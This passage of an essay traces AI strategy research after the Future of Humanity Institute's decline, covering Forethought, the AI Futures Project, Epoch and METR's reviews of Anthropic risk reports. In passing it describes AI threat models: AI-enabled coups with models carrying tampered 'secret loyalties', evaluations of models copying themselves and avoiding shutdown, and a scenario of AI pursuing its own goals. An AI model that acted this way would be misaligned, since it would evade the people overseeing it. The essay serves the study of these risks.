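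Commercial demand also came to matter for Apollo Research. At its launch, it hoped for full philanthropic or public funding and worried that selling audits would distort its incentives. In January 2026 it announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose as well as profit. It attributed the change partly to quickly growing demand for its research and evaluations, and set up a separate team to build safety products (Apollo Research, 2026). For Colson, polling was one part of a larger political effort. He also founded a separate lobbying group, the AI Policy Network, according to the AI Policy Institute.

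### How far to trust the founders' accounts

All four launch texts were advertisements of some kind. Epoch and ARC Evals were looking for staff, Apollo Research wanted donations, and the AI Policy Institute wanted press coverage. Founders who need money have good reason to describe a plan that funders already like, and they are unlikely to mention that they wanted to run their own organization or that a grant happened to be available. Even simple facts can be wrong. The AI Policy Institute's announcement gives the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% near the top and 86% further down.

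Founding accounts also change as organizations do. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* says that its founders wanted to help people understand AI "from a neutral perspective", a phrase missing from the 2022 announcement. Barnes's explanation became more general. In 2022 the project had a specific plan for company commitments. Years later, according to The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an interviewer asked what had persuaded Barnes that existing evaluations were inadequate. Barnes replied that AI was clearly important and people couldn't agree even on what current models could do. Both accounts could be true, but only the earlier one explains why the team tested for power-seeking rather than, say, medical knowledge.

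The announcements deserve more trust where they give dates, sponsors and names, which are easy to check, and where founders write something that could hurt them. Apollo Research promised that if its tests proved inadequate, it would make this widely known and argue against developing potentially dangerous models, even though it needed access from AI companies. Colson risked making his polls look biased by admitting that he wanted to shape opinion.

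A more serious problem is that these records come only from organizations that succeeded. Suppose ten teams had proposed strategy institutes in 2022 and ten had proposed data projects, and funders had accepted one institute and five data projects. The six successful teams might all have written sincerely about their missions without knowing how much the funders' preferences had mattered. The fourteen rejected teams would have left no founding records.

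Grant write-ups could help with this, but the available ones are mostly too short. Open Philanthropy's page on Epoch's first grant has two sentences on it and gives no reason for it. The page on Apollo Research's startup grant is only slightly longer. Open Philanthropy did give a reason for its 2021 contract with Rethink Priorities, so it could sometimes say more. Useful write-ups would list the alternatives the grantmaker considered, its main doubts about the project and the results that would justify a renewal. If grantmakers repeatedly turned down strategy proposals because they could not judge them, the rejections would be much better evidence than the grants.

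Interviews can fill some gaps. In one, Sevilla said that Open Philanthropy had paid him before Epoch existed. Interviews are less reliable about the order of events. Henshall's article originally stated that Sevilla paused his PhD after publishing the compute findings, but it was later corrected to say he paused it before. The order matters because someone who interrupts a degree before any public success is less likely to be following funders' preferences.

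Emails and early drafts from the months before each launch would be even more useful. They might show whether Karnofsky suggested evaluations to Barnes or the other way around, who provided Apollo Research's starter funding, and whether Colson considered another kind of think tank before settling on polls. They could also show whether any of the founders gave up on starting a strategy institute because they expected nobody to fund it.

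## What was lost and what has returned since 2024

By the end of 2023, FHI was about to close and the four new organizations were working on tests, data and polls. None of their founders had planned to take over FHI's work, and Apollo Research had openly left some strategic questions to others. How much that mattered depends on what the generalists had supplied and whether anyone else was supplying it.

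### What generalists supplied

Part of a generalist's job is to notice problems that nobody is working on. Evaluators can only test for dangers that somebody has already described, and pollsters can only ask about policies that somebody has proposed. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, credits Bostrom and Carl Shulman with pioneering the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration. Anthropic now has the subject on its agenda. Compiling data on training compute seems unlikely to have led anyone to that question.

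Generalists also weigh problems against one another. Suppose a government considers letting only one project build the most advanced AI. This would end the race between companies, which should leave more time for safety work, but it would also put the most powerful AI under one organization's control. The plan will probably appeal to people who study only accidents and be hated by people who study only abuses of power. Someone has to compare the two dangers to judge whether the plan is a good idea.

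*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, a forum post written after the United States passed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, argues that such comparisons are worth a lot. It estimates that the best ways to improve the outcome of AI are more than 100 times as effective as the typical one. The post gives no data for this estimate, but a much smaller difference would still matter. If the best project were only three times as good as the typical one, a funder with $100 million could spend $60 million finding it, and the remaining $40 million would still do as much good as $120 million spent on typical projects.

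The post distinguishes estimating single quantities, such as when advanced AI will arrive, from combining them into a model that can guide action. For example, two research programmes might each reduce the chance of catastrophe if they finish before advanced AI arrives. One needs 15 years and would reduce it by 10 percentage points, and the other needs four years and would reduce it by 3. If there is a 40% chance that advanced AI takes more than 15 years and a 90% chance that it takes more than four, the slow programme is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 points and the fast one 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If forecasters lower those chances to 10% and 60%, the slow programme is worth 1 point and the fast one 1.8, so the ranking reverses. A forecaster who knows nothing about the programmes wouldn't notice the reversal, and neither would a programme's staff if they didn't follow the forecasts.

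According to the post, hundreds of people were working on alignment in some way, but fewer than 20 were mainly trying to build such combined models. This was a guess, and the post acknowledges that people in AI governance may have had fuller models that they had not shared widely. The guess still fits Rethink Priorities' finding in late 2022 that people in the field agreed moderately about goals but had no common plan.

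People also need training to do this work, which FHI's Research Scholars Programme provided until the hiring freeze. 80,000 Hours still warns newcomers that there are very few jobs, that they often can't check their conclusions against reality, and that they may have no experienced researcher to ask. People who work alone also miss the feedback they would get in an institution.

But FHI trained its own members better than it trained outsiders. In 2019, three researchers not well connected to the main institutes published a case for more strategy research. One reader replied that they had heard about a "fair bit" of strategy discussion in private documents at places like FHI and OpenAI, and wondered whether to seek access or start a separate public discussion. So outsiders were missing much of the field's thinking even when FHI was near its largest.

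### AI-enabled coups

If the decline of generalist research did damage, at least one important problem should have gone largely unstudied until generalists returned. A good candidate is the AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Coup plotters today need soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs might obey whoever controls them. They might also have "secret loyalties", meaning they appear to serve a government or company but secretly serve someone who tampered with them.

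The subject received little attention in 2022 and 2023. None of the 12 policy ideas that Muehlhauser published in April 2023 was specifically about coups, although some, such as better information security, would have helped. Even *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* lists the claim that misaligned AI is a greater existential risk than misuse among the insights that had seemed fairly obvious.

The tests of that period could not have revealed the problem either. ARC Evals checked whether a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A model that always obeyed its owner would have looked safe, even though someone planning a coup would want such a model. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* makes a related point without mentioning coups. It notes that technical researchers would count both an AI that accepts correction and an AI that acts on its own good values as solutions to alignment, but that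 the two could lead to very different futures.

In April 2025 Forethought, a research group founded in 2024, published a long report on AI-enabled coups. Its lead author, Tom Davidson, had previously worked on Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations. Forethought's *Donate* reports that 80,000 Hours then made extreme power concentration the second problem on its list, and told Forethought that its research had been one of the main influences on the new ranking. It also says that Forethought began advising staff at AI companies about the risks it had described, and that Stefan Torges, a Forethought staff member, now develops policy proposals against coups and technical plans for auditing models for secret loyalties. Torges also works to get AI companies' security staff to prioritize protecting their systems from tampering.

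This is roughly the order Flynn had hoped for in 2017, since strategists first described a problem and then turned it into specialist work such as audits. But Forethought was asking for donations when it made these claims, and 80,000 Hours is not an independent judge, because Will MacAskill co-founded both organizations. It is also unclear whether FHI would have done better if it had not declined. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discussed in 2014 what might happen if one project gained an overwhelming lead, and FHI then had six years before the hiring freeze to build a field around the danger of coups.

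The most likely loss is therefore a delay of a couple of years in noticing problems that someone would have found eventually. Even a short delay could do harm if governments and companies make lasting decisions in the meantime. In 2023, for instance, the American government settled on reporting rules that covered training compute and safety tests. An earlier report on coups might have persuaded someone to ask who would control the models after they passed those tests.

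### The view that little was lost

When the institutes shrank, some strategists kept working in places where fewer people could see their work. Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy through the funding shortage after FTX collapsed, co-wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which the company published in October 2025. The report put the risk that Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Joe Carlsmith, another former Open Philanthropy strategist, also went to Anthropic.

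Funders do macrostrategy too. 80,000 Hours lists several where someone might do it, including a team at Coefficient Giving that works on special projects in case advanced AI arrives soon. It also mentions the "preparedness" teams at some AI companies. Strategists in these jobs can talk directly to decision-makers, which few people at FHI could do.

But an employer also decides which questions its strategists have time for, and 80,000 Hours warns that people in these jobs can't always concentrate on macrostrategy. Bowman and colleagues asked whether Anthropic's own models were dangerous. Anthropic's employees would find it awkward to address the broader question of whether the company makes the world safer by competing to build such models at all, and publish the answer "no". Funders have cut back as well. Forethought points out that Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team and Oxford's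 Global Priorities Institute no longer exist.

Private documents have some advantages over public research. In the 2019 discussion, one participant thought public strategy research would probably do more harm than good, because good research would contain information hazards and bad research would confuse people. One of the three researchers answered with counterexamples, including FHI's paper on the unilateralist's curse, which was public, good and apparently harmless. The sceptic replied that people had developed the ideas in such papers privately before publishing them. Both could accept small, partly independent teams that discuss drafts privately and publish the results, which is close to how FHI worked at its best.

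A more basic problem with a purely private system is that most decision-makers never see the documents. British civil servants writing their discussion paper for the 2023 summit could cite *Superintelligence* and Dafoe, but not a private memo at OpenAI. Newcomers also can't learn from such a memo, and critics can't correct it.

### Whether strategy can wait for better AI

Another reason to think that little was lost is that AI systems may soon do strategy research far better than people can. In a 2026 forum post, researchers at Forethought proposed a moderate version of this view. They expected the world's capacity for strategy research to grow 100-fold, and guessed that this would take about five years, though it might take anywhere from 1.5 to 15. If a question can wait until then, today's work on it may prove almost worthless, so strategists should concentrate on decisions that people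 will have to make before then.

Under this rule, strategists would mostly postpone questions such as how to divide up distant galaxies, what laws should govern superintelligent AI, or exactly how to treat AI systems that might have welfare. They would study how AI companies are likely to develop, which institutions might stop working, and which early decisions will be hard to reverse. They would also study coups that might happen soon, but mostly leave those that require much stronger AI until later. They would still spend a little time on postponed questions in case they were wrong about what could wait.

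One reader accepted the principle but thought it justified postponing much less work. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will do nothing useful, then working on the question now keeps about half its value. Some questions are more than twice as important as others, so a strategist could still be right to choose one that might be able to wait.

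The same reasoning gives a rule for dividing researchers among questions. Suppose the value each additional person adds to a question is inversely proportional to the number already working on it. The best number of people for that question is then proportional to its importance multiplied by the chance that AI will not do the work in time. The table applies this rule to 12 researchers who divide their time between an urgent question and an equally important one that might be able to wait.

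| Chance that AI does the work in time | Value of work on that question now | Researchers on the urgent question | Researchers on the other question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | About 50% | 8 | 4 |
| 90% | About 10% | 11 | 1 |

They disagreed mainly about how high that chance can reasonably be. The reader thought it was hard to get above 90%, because a single AI company might make all the progress and not use it for strategy, outsiders might not have access to the best tools, or AI might become excellent at engineering while remaining poor at philosophy. Even a good answer could come too late for people to get used to the idea. One of the researchers replied that more than 90% was often reasonable. He gave the example that people before the Industrial Revolution could have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone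 reached the moon. He also thought strategists should ask how much influence they have in the worlds where help never comes, instead of just discounting the value of their work.

Some evidence supports the reader's worry about uneven abilities. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that solved some software tasks no public model had solved before in METR's tests. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and misjudged which information mattered, and deciding what matters is most of a strategist's job. Newer models may already be better at this, so the result casts doubt on how soon AI will do strategy well rather than on whether it ever will.

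Other readers raised practical objections. One argued that people need to do some strategy research themselves to recognize good work from an AI, just as it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do. The same reader wondered whether Forethought should stop doing strategy for its own sake and focus on handing it over to AI safely. A second reader pointed out that some preparations, such as monitoring for new diseases, take years to carry out no matter how quickly an AI can plan them.

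None of this gives much support to the idea that generalist research was unnecessary in 2022 and 2023. The researchers who wanted to postpone many questions explicitly denied that near-term strategy was settled and only needed carrying out. Decisions about training compute thresholds and chip export controls couldn't wait. The argument for postponement applies better to parts of FHI's work that nobody needed to replace quickly, such as its research on settling space.

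### Forethought and the AI Futures Project

Forethought started in mid-2024, within months of FHI's closure, and announced itself in March 2025. MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start effective altruism, founded it with Davidson, Max Dalton and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. It grew out of seminars and private documents. Forethought named FHI and Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team as its models. It promised to take strange ideas seriously, let senior researchers choose their own subjects, and write mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government.

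Its first major paper was *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and former FHI scholar Fin Moorhouse. They argue that once AI can do research, the world might see a century of technological progress in a decade. This would raise many problems besides misaligned AI, including new weapons of mass destruction, automated armies, dictatorship, and the rights of digital beings. They also argue that people couldn't leave all of these problems to future AI systems, because some decisions would have to be made before those systems exist and would be hard to undo.

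Speed is the main difficulty. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, and countries began signing the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, 23 years later. If technology had moved ten times as fast, diplomats would have needed to finish in a little over two years, but negotiations would still have taken as long as they did. The argument depends on whether AI research can accelerate that much. Forethought studied this in a separate paper on whether automating AI research would speed up AI progress.

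Forethought published more than 20 papers in its first year. Some argue that strategists have focused too much on avoiding disaster and too little on making the future as good as possible. Forethought says its research led Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, to create a fund for AI safety companies.

Forethought remains small and has much less money than the leading specialists. It launched with about a year's funding from two wealthy donors and asked for another $1–2 million to hire more people and extend its funding to two years in total. A year of its work therefore cost at most about $2 million. METR's commitments of $71 million over six months in 2026 are more than 35 times that. Forethought has always planned to grow slowly, but its leader later wrote that it might soon find more good researchers than it could afford.

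Forethought's search for funding shows that a grantmaker's opinion can differ from its donors' preferences. Coefficient Giving's staff evaluated Forethought and recommended it to other donors, but it wasn't a good fit for what Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main source of money, wanted to fund at the time. The reasons aren't public. Forethought's leader described the research as a high-variance bet whose value is hard to calculate.

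The AI Futures Project studies similar questions by writing detailed scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. In the scenario, an American company uses AI to speed up its research while competing with China, and its models develop goals of their own. In one ending, the race continues until AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its AI, which leaves a small group with enormous power.

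A scenario is a good way to combine partial findings because the parts have to fit together. A forecaster can estimate when AI will automate research without considering how China would respond, but someone writing a month-by-month story can't leave that out. But a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. If a scenario depends on ten events and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole sequence has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). Such a scenario is more useful for finding decisions people might face than for predicting the date of each event.

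The AI Futures Project published a revised forecasting model in December 2025, eight months after *AI 2027*. In July 2026 it released another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which was included in the AI safety newsletter *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Thomas Larsen helped edit *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* before co-writing *AI 2027*, so at least one person behind that appeal went on to do the kind of work it asked for.

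Besides Forethought and the AI Futures Project, Rethink Priorities has a new AI strategy team, years after its earlier AI governance team became a policy think tank. The new team had not published anything when 80,000 Hours wrote its guide. The guide also mentions ACS Research, which studies how people might gradually lose influence to AI without any sudden takeover. 80,000 Hours estimates that only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research related to AI. FHI alone had about 40 staff at its peak, but they also worked on biosecurity and other subjects, so generalist research on AI may be close to its earlier size, even though the field it is supposed to guide has grown far larger.

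### Tests that expire and METR's wider judgements

Some specialists have moved toward generalists' questions, partly because their tests have become too easy for AI. In July 2025, Epoch introduced Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, with problems that research mathematicians had written to be extremely difficult. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98%. Epoch declared the tier saturated after about 14 months, meaning that scores are too high to show which of the strongest models is better.

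Epoch had already prepared a replacement, the benchmark of open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the best model scored 3% on it. Tier 4 scores also began in single figures, so a low starting score doesn't mean the new test will last. Epoch's records of training compute should stay useful for longer, because a new model doesn't change how much compute an old one used.

Strategic judgements also become outdated. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* expected one of a handful of existing companies to develop human-level AI, partly because so few serious competitors had appeared. Elon Musk's xAI was founded in 2023 and was soon among the leading developers. In a reply to a commenter, the post's writer also estimated that AI would go from unremarkable to controlling the world in about a year or two, but later withdrew this and gave a median of 3.5 years, with a 90% range from six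 months to 15 years. But unlike a saturated test, which can no longer measure progress, the method of combining estimates still works when the estimates change.

METR has had similar trouble with its tests. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on what the model could do, but it couldn't set one without more hard tasks. METR instead combined the results with past trends and some information from Anthropic, and judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

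METR now makes broader judgements about risk as well. It reviewed the Anthropic report that Karnofsky co-wrote in 2025. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Both projects required METR to consider what the models could do, what they might try to do, and whether the companies would catch them.

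Its October 2026 review is a clear example. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of that July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The reviewers had to decide which evidence deserved the most weight, much as a strategist would, because no test score could have led directly to this verdict. One of them, Nikola Jurkovic, had helped develop the ideas in *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*.

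The verdict is still much narrower than what FHI attempted. It covers one kind of risk from one company's models over a short period. If those models are safe mainly because they are weak, the next question is whether Anthropic should build stronger ones, which also depends on its competitors, governments and the danger of a coup.

METR also relies on the companies it judges. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review, although it didn't remove anything. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR got much more access the following month, when it assessed how far AI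 was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to keep other developers from using it.

Cotra (2026) had warned about this kind of problem in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She wrote that people were talking about outside groups "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies before anyone had settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wanted companies to publish more of their evidence, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that outsiders can't examine. METR's wider judgements are more useful to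 a government than a score on 38 software tasks, but they are harder to check, which was the original complaint about strategy research.
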